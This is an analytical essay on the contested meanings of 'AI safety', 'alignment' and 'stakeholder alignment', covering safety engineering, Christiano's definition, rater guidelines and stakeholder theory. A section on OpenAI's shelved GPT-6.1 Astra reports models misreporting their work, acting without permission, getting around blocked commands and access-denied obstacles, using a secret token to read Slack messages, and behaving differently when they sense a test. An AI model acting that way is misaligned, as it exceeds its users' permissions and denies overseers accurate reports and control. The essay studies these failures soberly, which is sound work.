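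Khlaaf and West extend the objection to capability testing, in which evaluators find out what a model can do, including things that would help a criminal or an enemy. Such a test can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it would occur in a particular use, how many people it would reach or how much of it society would tolerate. Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be useful when evaluators combine them with systematic safety thinking, but they object that AI companies offer the tests as a substitute for that thinking, even in military applications.

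The critics also think the confusion has changed who decides which risks to accept. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. A laboratory that chooses its own tests and pass mark does both. This part of the criticism would apply even if the tests were excellent.

Finally, Khlaaf and West describe damage to the reputation of the word "safety". US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won not by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. In their view, Vance could treat safety as an obstacle to building because talk of alignment and speculative capabilities had separated the word from its older meaning.

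### The complaint that the umbrella is too wide

People who worry about extinction have a different complaint. Yudkowsky and Aguirre want separate names for separate problems, and Albergotti gives a practical reason. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm. Albergotti asks readers to imagine it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No organisation could do all of that well, and Albergotti thinks the people who guard against bioweapons probably shouldn't also check whether an image generator reflects ethnic diversity.

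The other practical worry is political. In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee told Albergotti of a concern that conservatives might dismiss all of AI safety as "woke AI", because the broad definition groups contentious subjects such as content moderation with uncontentious ones such as bioweapons. Vance's remark suggests that politicians can turn against the word as a whole. But Khlaaf and West blame talk of alignment for that hostility, while the attendee's reasoning would blame talk of bias. Neither explanation comes with evidence about how politicians understand the word "safety".

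Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who study AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they broaden any word for efforts against extinction in order to kill those efforts. He offers no evidence for this motive. One simpler explanation is that researchers who had studied harmful algorithms for years reasonably thought their work was already about safety.

Some people in this group dislike "safety" for a reason that narrowing the word to extinction would not fix. A system too weak to do anything useful is safe, so a laboratory could succeed by that standard without helping anyone manage the more powerful systems that others build.

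### The case for breadth

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most developed defence of the broad meaning, counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. They compare this with two narrower definitions, one limited to work on catastrophes from future systems and the other to work using the methods of safety engineering. Using conceptual engineering, they ask which concept would serve people best rather than what the word currently means. They want a concept that explains why the field's existing topics belong together and that helps to reduce harm.

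On the first count, they argue that both narrower boundaries would split the field's existing research. Research on what a model computes internally, or on how it handles hostile inputs, applies to present systems as much as to future ones and has no special connection with catastrophe. An engineering boundary would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would tend to seek power. Harms of very different severity can also share a cause. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text that developers trained them on, and researchers who studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss this shared cause.

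In their second argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One chooses its projects and experts purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two do the same, but one considers only catastrophes and the other only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the unrestricted community to prevent the most harm. To those who fear that it would neglect extinction, they reply that work on extinction would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

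This is close to being true by definition. A community that correctly ranks every project by the harm it will prevent can't do worse for having more projects to choose from. But real funders can't observe how much harm a project will prevent. To rank a project on extinction against one on biased lending, they would have to agree on how likely extinction is, which is a large part of what divides the two camps. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes would not be worth more, and Yudkowsky would surely expect the opposite. A separate name works somewhat like a reserved budget, which wastes money if everyone judges well but protects a neglected problem if they don't.

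Albergotti's comparison with a workplace regulator doesn't refute Harding and Kirk-Giannini either, because a broad field can contain specialised organisations. Medicine includes both dermatology and epidemic control, and nobody expects one clinic to handle both. Their real disagreement with Albergotti is over how far to integrate the work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences and oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI laboratories, while Albergotti would keep the teams apart.

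Their definition also excludes research on whether anyone has the right to exercise power through an AI system, on transparency for its own sake, and on how AI could help people to flourish. Work on accountability counts as safety only insofar as it prevents future harm, though its main aim is justice for people a system has already harmed. Many AI ethics researchers care most about these subjects, so even the broadest available definition of safety would cover only part of their work.

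### A biased hiring tool and a designed pathogen

Whether a system counts as safe can depend on how broadly the word is defined. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights includes discrimination among the harms that a safe system must avoid. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could count as safe under the bill and fail the Blueprint, or satisfy the Blueprint and still cause the critical harm that the bill was meant to prevent. Wang calls a shared but loosely defined idea like safety a "boundary object".

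Suppose a company's hiring tool has learned from past decisions and now rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The IEC's definition of safety does not cover this harm, because a lost job offer is not an injury, an illness or damage to property, but that is different from calling the tool safe. Fearnley and Habli list biased hiring as an example of horizontal creep. Khlaaf's severity scale could cover it under "consequential error to many individuals", and her method would then involve estimating how often the tool makes such errors and deciding what rate is tolerable. Yudkowsky, who wants a separate name for unfair lending, would presumably want one for this too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on making the tool less biased as AI safety, but probably not a project to win compensation for the women it had rejected.

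The hiring tool also supports Khlaaf's distinction between alignment and safety. If the employer asked for people like those it had hired before, the tool is doing what the employer wanted, and the harm comes from the request. Excluding the rejected women's case from "safety" does them little harm if discrimination law covers it, but it does more if research money and seats on advisory committees go only to people who work on "safety". This is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about what the term covers.

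A model that helps someone design a pathogen is an easier case in one respect, because a deadly epidemic is harm on anyone's definition, but a person has to misuse the model first. Engineers plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which IEC defines as unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". That definition fits a worker who props open a guard to save time better than it fits a terrorist. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile people, and this would make the pathogen a matter of safety. Yet Khlaaf and West say that general tests for misuse do not identify hazards in the traditional engineering sense. Their demand for context is still useful, because the same model might be acceptable on a vaccine laboratory's isolated computers and unacceptable as a free download. Separate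 names for extinction risks and for harms such as unfair loans would not settle the case, because an engineered disease that killed 10,000 people would fit neither category.

The pathogen example also shows a weakness in the simple threshold from the factory example. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing the model added 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people. The expected toll would be ten deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 million for each of the world's eight billion people. That is tens of thousands of times below Starr's limit, but few people would accept the release on those grounds. Engineers have a second measure, called societal risk, which relates the frequency of an event to the number of people it affects. Even established industries have few agreed limits for it. Britain had adopted only one criterion when HSE issued its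 circular on major accidents, and Khlaaf and West found in 2025 that governments had yet to agree on any tolerable levels of risk for AI.

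## Alignment: with what and with whose wishes

Khlaaf describes an alignment goal as a statement of what people want a system to do. This description doesn't specify which people, or which of their wants, the system should follow. Kirk and colleagues collect papers that propose aligning AI with people's standards, motives, goals, expectations or norms of communication, or with the preferences people state, reveal through their choices, or would have under ideal conditions.

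### One request, six objects of alignment

Suppose a tenant named Tom is behind on his rent and tells an AI agent that manages his email, "Delete everything from my landlord." An agent aligned with his instruction deletes every message. An agent aligned with his intention keeps the message containing his lease, because Tom only wanted to be rid of the weekly reminders and had forgotten the lease was there. Developers usually record preferences as choices between finished results, and Tom would probably choose an empty inbox delivered without questions. That result would be against his interests, because one unread message sets a deadline for contesting an eviction.

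The company that built the agent may require it to ask before deleting anything permanently. Moral values could count against the deletion for the sake of a former flatmate, rather than Tom or the company, because the messages contain the only proof that the flatmate paid half the deposit.

An agent that deletes everything is aligned with Tom's instruction, and probably with his preferences, but misaligned with the rest. Calling it "aligned" tells a listener very little unless the speaker says with what. Most requests don't cause this trouble. When someone asks for a soup recipe, the same answer usually satisfies all six, which may be why people get by with one word for them.

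### Christiano's narrow definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) tried to give "alignment" a narrow meaning in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. He calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

The definition is about the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H actually prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. Better information would make A more helpful, but not more aligned. Christiano also excludes the problem of working out which actions are right. He excludes precautions such as locking an AI in a secure box because they deal with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's but don't prevent that difference.

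By this definition, an AI that loyally helps a burglar is aligned with the burglar. The definition also means that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is aligned. An agent that deleted Tom's lease might have been trying to please him but misjudged what he wanted, while one that kept it might have done so only because it expected somebody to check.

Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". One difficulty is what it means for software to try. He rejected the idea that a system tries to achieve whatever its training rewarded, by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without making them aim at it. He found "what H wants" even more problematic. In Tom's case, the phrase could refer to his instruction, his intention or his preferences, and the definition doesn't specify which.

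Christiano had earlier used "the alignment problem" more broadly, for the task of building systems that share human values, including clarifying what those values are. He had no strong view about which problem should get the name, as long as there was some term for the narrow one.

### What the raters are told

Kirk and colleagues called alignment an empty signifier because researchers stated it as a goal that hardly anyone would oppose, such as an assistant "aligned with human values", without saying whose values they meant. Researchers can leave this open only while they discuss alignment in the abstract. To train a model, developers need data, often people's judgements of its answers, and somebody has to decide what to ask those people. Deciding which values matter then also involves deciding whose values to use.

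Under their framework, developers state two decisions. The first is whether raters judge answers in general or for a named quality, such as honesty. The second is who decides what the terms mean. In a prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed definitions for raters to apply, while in a descriptive approach, raters use their own understanding.

| | Broad: overall quality | Specific: a named quality |
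|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive: the developer defines the terms** | "Which summary is best?", with detailed guidance on what makes a summary good | "Is this answer safe?", with safety defined by the company's principles |
| **Descriptive: raters define the terms** | "Which answer do you prefer?", with no guidance | "Which answer is more harmful?", with raters deciding what counts as harm |

The second decision determines how to interpret disagreement. If two raters disagree under a prescriptive approach, at least one has probably misapplied the guidelines. Under a descriptive approach, their disagreement may be what the researchers want to study. Kirk and colleagues found an early paper on summarising that called judging summaries subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away raters' differences as "noise". The phrase "aligned with human preferences" applies equally well to both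 approaches.

The first decision is a trade-off between broad and specific questions. A broad question can reveal qualities that nobody thought to list, but the answers don't show why raters preferred one output, and raters may rely on shortcuts such as its length. Asking about specific qualities avoids some of these problems but may leave out other qualities that matter.

A developer who fills in this framework tells readers what the raters did, but not whether they were asked to do the right thing or whether the model learned it. Sorting existing datasets also takes judgement. One team stated the general aim of "quality" but gave its raters guidelines detailed enough to recommend the present tense. That example also limits the comparison with empty signifiers, because the aim sounded empty but anyone who read the guidelines could find out what the model was being aligned with.

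### "Values" without a definition

Many researchers say they are aligning AI with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked at what these researchers mean. They started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and closely read 94 that treated value alignment as a central subject.

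Most of the 94 papers did not define values. Smart and colleagues had not planned to check this, because they assumed that papers about value alignment would discuss values, but they added the question after a first reading, when they saw how few did. They also added a question about whether the papers' researchers had consulted any people, since many had used language models instead.

The papers relied heavily on preferences instead of values. People pick the better of two answers, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer they pick. Smart and colleagues trace this approach to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They object that the approach can reduce complex ideas, rooted in a particular culture, to choices between two options. Someone who knew only that Tom liked his empty inbox could not tell that he also thinks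 flatmates should get their deposits back.

Smart and colleagues' sampling probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences. One of their four starting papers has "Human Preferences" in its title and the others belong to the same line of work, so researchers who cited them were likely to use similar methods. The missing definitions are harder to attribute to the sampling, because Smart and colleagues had already discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Even so, researchers who leave "values" undefined in their introduction can still report exactly what their raters compared in the experiment.

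The European Parliament uses models from the AI company Anthropic to provide access to its archives. According to Smart and colleagues, the Parliament chose them because Anthropic claimed that its training method makes them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. This is closer to a documented case of officials relying on the vocabulary than the danger Khlaaf and West describe. But the account rests on earlier work by one of the co-authors, Kris Shrishak, and a reader would want the Parliament's own records to check whether it chose the models because of that claim or because of price and accuracy.

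### Products and superintelligence

Researchers who worry about loss of control complain of a different confusion. In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer plex argues that "alignment" now covers two problems. Product alignment means getting an AI system to do roughly what its users ask, while superintelligence alignment means knowing how to build a mind so that things would still go well if it became far more capable than people. In plex's view, progress on the first has given much of the AI safety community a false sense of security about the second.

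In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger dates the spread of the product sense of "alignment" to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Given a list pairing English fruit names with French ones that ended at "Apple", GPT-3 would probably supply "Pomme", but such models needed alignment techniques to follow instructions. Specialists had used "alignment" to mean getting a model to *want* to do what people want, which is close to Christiano's definition, while newcomers used it to mean getting the model to *do* what people want. A model that mistranslates because its French is poor is misaligned only under the newcomers' definition.

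Some people who use "alignment" in the newer sense no longer seem to connect it with extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The word's meaning may have shifted even further. One person who attended a corporate presentation on AI recalled the speaker defining alignment as getting tools for coding, search and image generation to work together harmoniously. This is one listener's recollection, and the speaker may not have taken the word from AI research, since managers talked about aligning teams and goals long before language models.

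As plex points out, alignment work in the product sense makes AI more useful immediately, suits the skills of the companies' staff and gives quick results that funders can judge. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in 2023, similarly complained that alignment researchers were really working on how to build a product people would pay for.

These criticisms would matter little if methods that work on products also worked on superintelligence. In plex's view there is strong reason to expect trouble, because ordinary experiments assume that researchers can survive a failed trial and that their subject isn't faking the data, and a superhuman system could violate both assumptions. One commenter asked for evidence that present methods would fail, and suggested that principles might become more deeply ingrained with each generation of models. Another asked for evidence that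 the methods would succeed. The author admitted that the post hadn't explained why each method would break down. The disagreement is partly about who has to prove what before companies go ahead.

Commenters also criticised plex's standard, under which a system isn't aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks another model's safeguards and enables dangerous research. One commenter imagined a well-meaning model, cut off from the outside world, whose users say they need such an attack to study defences. If the model must refuse even then, the commenter argued, no generally intelligent model could meet the standard. Another argued that governments could use surveillance to stop people from building dangerous AI, as they do with nuclear weapons, so the model need not provide all the protection. If that is right, how well aligned a superintelligence must be depends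 partly on the society around it.

The "original sense" is also less settled than plex suggests. Christiano wrote in 2018 that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one by mistake. By plex's standard, a system is not aligned if it could be used to build a successor that breaks its guardrails. Although plex knows of Christiano's definition and treats it as a conscious departure from the original, specialists already disagreed about the word before companies were selling chatbots.

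One commenter proposed the terms "local alignment" and "asymptotic alignment" to make the difference clearer. Local alignment is good behaviour that holds within a known range of conditions. Asymptotic alignment requires some reason to believe that uncertainty about a model's alignment shrinks as the model does more work. Plex accepted these terms as more exact and worried only that they were less catchy. An advantage of "local" is that it leads listeners to ask which conditions the speaker means.

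Even a complete technical solution to alignment would not settle whose wishes an AI system serves. Krueger warns that AI systems might end up aligned with companies that care about profit and not fundamentally about people. People who treat "solving alignment" as the same thing as preventing catastrophe assume this problem won't arise.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision to scrap a model in September 2026 suggests that "aligned" is more than a word of praise. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks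 without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, although the model was better than earlier ones at long tasks and at writing.

Journalists explained the tests differently. Mint's version defines alignment as how well a model does what humans would like it to do. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters summary of the same story, says alignment tests assess whether a system follows human intent. These standards differ for Tom, who would like an empty inbox but intends to lose only the reminders.

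OpenAI's own tests are more definite than either description. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, describes tests of honesty and of obedience to restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra probably faced similar ones. In one test, a second AI model blocks a command, and the model under test fails if it retries something similar or finds a way around the block. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When office tasks ran into obstacles such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Another test removes a needed search tool and checks whether the final answer discloses that it was missing. Sol failed this test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

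These tests are specific and prescriptive, in Kirk and colleagues' terms. Of the six possible objects of alignment, they come closest to a developer's rules, combined with OpenAI's idea of what users would accept. OpenAI gives its second-highest severity grade to behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". In one such case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. An agent that did well on all these tests would probably ask Tom before deleting his messages and tell him truthfully what it had deleted, but nobody could infer from its scores whether it would mention the eviction deadline or the flatmate's deposit.

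OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence against the charge that alignment can't be tested. OpenAI can name events that count as failures, and such failures led it to shelve the model. Outsiders can check much less, because none of these news reports gives a score or the threshold for passing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, only quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

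Setting the bar also means choosing between wishes. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI has to balance staying within the user's permission against avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Some users might have preferred it for that reason. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That may be a milder fault than the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell without a published bar.

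The case is a much weaker answer to Krueger and plex, because they worry about a model's goals and OpenAI's tests measure its behaviour. A model can behave well while having bad goals, or behave badly while having good ones. OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness and to reading users' instructions too permissively. By Christiano's definition, an assistant that misunderstands what it is allowed to do while trying to help is still aligned, so he would class some of what OpenAI counts as misalignment as mere error.

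The opposite case, in which a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, is more worrying because the model would pass. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and found 34 serious violations by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. But GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer violations at the second-highest grade. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that didn't appear in the written reasoning still could.

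OpenAI's tests thus give "aligned" a local meaning, in the commenter's sense of good behaviour under known conditions. The company warns in its technical report that a model with no observed failures may still break restrictions elsewhere, but it was less careful in its publicity. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026) quotes the company calling the model the most intelligent and aligned "in the world", whereas the results above compare it only with OpenAI's own earlier models. This fits the pattern that LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting, in which a grand claim rests on a narrow measure, although nobody has surveyed what readers took OpenAI's claim to mean. Engadget described the model's improved alignment as covering everything from following templates to speaking more transparently.

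## Stakeholder alignment: who is counted and who decides

The phrase "aligned with human values" leaves open whose values are meant. People who notice this often answer "stakeholders", meaning anyone who affects a system's decisions or is affected by them. "Stakeholder alignment" sounds more definite than "alignment" because it seems to specify whose wishes count. To make it definite, a speaker would have to say who the stakeholders are and what happens when they disagree.

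### A word from corporate strategy

The word "stakeholder" came into AI from business. Staff at the Stanford Research Institute used it in the 1960s, and the management scholar R. Edward Freeman made it well known with *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), which drew on his work with executives at the telephone company AT&T. Freeman took the viewpoint of senior managers, who he argued needed an explicit strategy for dealing with any group that could affect the firm or be affected by it. His approach didn't give these groups a vote in how the company was run.

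*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) explains that the theory that grew out of Freeman's book defines "stakeholder" in a wide and a narrow sense. The wide definition covers everyone who can affect the organisation's purpose or be affected by it, while the narrow one covers only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. A family living next to a factory is a stakeholder on the wide definition but probably not on the narrow one. AI researchers adapted the theory by replacing the firm with the AI system. The word also took on a moral meaning in the process, so leaving a group out now counts as failing in a duty to it.

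The wide definition includes many people. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a publicly available system. They focus especially on "secondary stakeholders", who influence AI systems without a direct contract with them. Many people become secondary stakeholders just by posting online, because companies train models on what they write.

In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that how much attention managers give a group depends on how many of three attributes they think it has: power over the firm, a legitimate claim and an urgent one. Suppose a software company builds an AI system that ranks a city's applications for social housing. The city's housing director can cancel the contract, is entitled to make demands and wants the system by spring, so the company will listen to him. An applicant with a sick child and a damp flat has a legitimate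 and urgent claim but no power, so she needs someone powerful to take it up.

This test can predict whom managers will notice, but those may be the wrong people. Groups can also become harder to ignore by gaining power. Ajmani and colleagues mention the volunteer moderators of the discussion site Reddit, who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's data deals with AI firms.

### Two senses of "stakeholder alignment"

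Managers use "stakeholder alignment" to mean that the parties to a project agree. The software company's project manager achieves this by meeting with the lawyers, the sales team and the housing director until nobody objects to the plan. In AI research, the phrase can instead mean how well a system fits the wishes of several groups. To measure that, a researcher might show the system's rankings to applicants, current tenants and the city's caseworkers, and record how often each group approves.

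Agreement among the parties to a project is separate from whether the system does what the people it affects want. The lawyers, the sales team and the director might all agree on a system that most applicants would hate. Or the system might rank people just as applicants would want while the company and the city still disagree about who pays for it.

Because the two senses share a name, readers can easily mistake a claim in one for a claim in the other. If the company announces that it "achieved full stakeholder alignment before launch", it may be referring to a meeting of eight people, but an applicant could reasonably think that people like her had approved the system. Conversely, a research team might report that the system is "aligned with stakeholder preferences" because its rankings match the answers of 200 applicants in a survey. A councillor could take this to mean that applicants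 have agreed to let software rank them, when they said only which applications they would put first.

Software developers already use "stakeholder" for both insiders and outsiders. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, quote an engineering standard that defines a stakeholder as anyone with "a right, share, claim, or interest" in a system, a definition that covers the company's lawyers as well as the applicants. A designer they interviewed spoke of balancing what "the stakeholders" want against what the end users expect, using the term to mean people inside the organisation.

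### Three groups and three policies

Even a speaker who means the technical sense, and who lists the groups, has not yet said enough. Suppose the city is considering three policies for its housing system. Policy A puts the people who have waited longest first, policy B puts the people with the worst health problems first, and policy C puts people with local jobs first. The applicants fall into three groups:

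| Group | Share of applicants | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families who have waited for years | 45% | A | B | C |
| People with a recent illness or disability | 35% | B | C | A |
| Local workers | 20% | C | A | B |

If each group has one vote, two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the city picks, a majority would prefer a specific alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Counting individual applicants doesn't remove the cycle, since 65% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. In this example, the cycle disappears only if one group has more than half of the votes.

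The city can still reach a decision, but the result depends on the rule:

- If the policy with the most first choices wins, the city adopts A.
- If each applicant gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, B wins with 115 points for every 100 applicants, against 110 for A and 75 for C.
- If the city holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins.
- If each group can veto its last choice, no policy survives, and the city keeps whatever it has now.

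The city could therefore adopt any of the three policies and say it had followed its stakeholders' preferences. Whoever picks the rule, or just the order of the votes, may have more influence than any of the groups.

Developers of AI systems can make this choice without noticing. Suppose the company shows applicants pairs of policies, asks which they prefer, and trains the system towards the policy that wins most often. For every 100 applicants who judge all three pairs, B wins 115 comparisons, A wins 110 and C wins 75. These totals are the same as under the points rule, so the company has adopted that rule without anyone proposing it. It has also weighted each group by its share of the people who answered.

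Real preferences need not form a cycle. If the question were whether to reserve 10%, 20% or 30% of flats for medical emergencies, most people would prefer the figures closer to their favourite. The middle voter's favourite would then beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. Sometimes the groups agree. But the city would still have to choose a decision rule and how much weight to give each person's preferences. A majority vote lets many people with a little to gain outvote a few with a lot to lose. Someone also has to decide whether 20 caseworkers, who will use the system every day, should together count as much as 2,000 applicants, and whether a person facing homelessness should count for more than one who wants a shorter journey to work.

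*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) treats identifying the stakeholders and setting rules for combining their answers as separate steps. One of its examples from outside AI is an Indian law on the compulsory purchase of land, which specifies both whose consent counts and how much is needed. If the government acquires land for a private company to use for a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent.

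### "Stakeholders" in British technology policy

In *Who's at stake?* (2025), Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues studied how the British government uses the word "stakeholder". They started from the UK Digital Strategy and followed references and related links to collect 194 policy documents, dating from 2017 to early 2023, on data, AI, online platforms and similar subjects. They included the government's responses to public consultations but not the submissions themselves, because they wanted to know which views had reached the finished policy.

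The word "stakeholder" appeared in 141 of the documents. Of these, 81% used it at least once with no qualifier, as in "we will consult stakeholders", while 46% specified a type, such as "industry stakeholders". Many documents did both. Taylor and colleagues counted 703 unqualified uses, nearly five times the number for the most common qualified type.

These figures show that the bare word is common, but not that readers couldn't tell who was meant. A document that lists the groups it consulted on page two and calls them "stakeholders" on page three counts toward the 81%, although its readers know who they are. A better measure of vagueness would be the share of documents that never identify their stakeholders.

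The most worrying examples are in the government's responses to consultations, which tended to use the word "stakeholder" most. A response might report that "some stakeholders" opposed a proposal, and the reader can't tell whether these were three trade associations or 300 members of the public. Taylor and colleagues also noticed that phrases such as "a range of stakeholders" tended to appear in plans for the future, whereas descriptions of past work more often mentioned only groups that were already involved. They call the vague promises non-performative, Ahmed's term for announcements that take the place of action.

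Taylor and colleagues sorted the documents' citations by source to see whose views the documents represented. Half of all citations (50.4%) were to the British government. Industry accounted for 15%, academics 13%, the media 8%, civil society 7%, and foreign governments and international bodies 6%. Some policies relied more on government sources as they developed. The government's share of citations rose from 58% in the National AI Strategy to 79% in the action plan that followed it a year later.

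Citations are a poor measure of influence, though. A regulator that refers readers to its own guidance is telling them what the rules are, and Taylor and colleagues found that Britain's data-protection regulator did this often. A company can change a policy in a private meeting without being cited, and a document may cite a source to disagree with it. Citations also miss indirect influence. Taylor and colleagues describe a few early reports that drew on a wide range of sources and that later documents cited heavily. A charity whose views shaped such a report would have influenced every policy built on it, but the later citations would all count as "government".

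A more direct study would compare what each group asked for in a consultation with what changed between the draft policy and the final one. Taylor and colleagues suggest similar future research. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that readers often can't trace whose views shaped a policy. This is a failure of accountability even if the government listened to everybody.

Their first recommendation is to stop using the word "stakeholder" and name the groups instead. They cite the Children's Commissioner, who promotes children's rights in England. Her office's reports never used the word, referred specifically to children and parents, and were among those that relied most on civil society. The reports are a good model for clear writing, but they don't show that dropping the word makes officials consult more widely. The Commissioner's job is to speak for one group, so her office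 would probably name children whatever vocabulary it preferred. Officials could also replace "key stakeholders" with "key partners" without telling readers anything more.

### Whom developers involve

Kallina and colleagues compared the reasons official guidance gives for involving stakeholders with what developers do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, Amnesty International and the White House, but left out guidance written by companies. The two most common reasons, each given by 26 organisations, were to shift power over decisions towards the people affected and to understand the setting in which a system will work. Others included spotting risks earlier and letting the public scrutinise the system.

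They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one system that the person had worked on, which made it harder to report good intentions instead of what was actually done. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%), to understand their concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give a say to the people the system affected.

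The survey found a similar gap in who took part in development. While 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% of the whole sample had involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who would not use it themselves, such as the applicants in the housing example, but 11% of the sample had involved such people. By comparison, 58% had involved typical end users.

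The 28% and the 4% are both shares of all 130 respondents, so they don't show how many of those who expected to affect the public involved it. An appendix gives that figure as about 8%, or three out of 37. Among the other 93, two had involved the public. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these rates and concluded that whether a system affected a group had no bearing on whether developers involved it. Their data can't support that conclusion, because only five respondents had involved the public, too few for the test to detect anything but a very large difference. The low numbers are better evidence for their main point, that developers seldom involve people who are neither customers nor users.

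The 4% may also be slightly too low, because someone who tested a public app on ordinary people could have reported involving "typical end-users" and left "the general public" unticked. That explanation doesn't apply to people who never use the system.

The sample has other limits. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. Prolific couldn't filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related job skills and on respondents' own accounts of their experience. Most respondents were men (82%) and lived in Europe (84%), and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The survey's percentages therefore can't be generalized to the industry. Kallina and colleagues argue that stakeholder involvement may be worse than the survey suggests, because their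 recruitment notices mentioned it and probably attracted people who care about it. That may be right, but beginners may also know little about whom their company consults, which would make involvement look worse than it is.

The interviews help explain the survey. Eight of the ten interviewees said most work with outsiders happened late, once there was something to show them. By then, users can ask for a clearer button but can't easily question whether the system should exist. None of the interviewees described deciding a system's purpose with its users or others it would affect, and nearly all said management or a client had set it. One technical worker had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. He summed up the response as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

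Mitchell, Agle and Wood's test would predict this, since a vulnerable group without power gets attention when newspaper coverage gives it some. It also fits Freeman's original advice quite well. Developers who consult the people their revenue depends on are managing stakeholders competently. Official guidance calls for something different under the same name, so Kallina and colleagues recommend more specific terms. They suggest "participatory development" for work that includes people who are affected by the system but don't use it, and "expert involvement" for consulting specialists who don't represent those people.

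### How much say participants get

A developer can involve all the right people and still ignore them. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described an eight-rung ladder of citizen participation. On the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to change the participants instead of the plan. The middle three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called them tokenism, because people can hear and speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. Citizens share in the decision or make it only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

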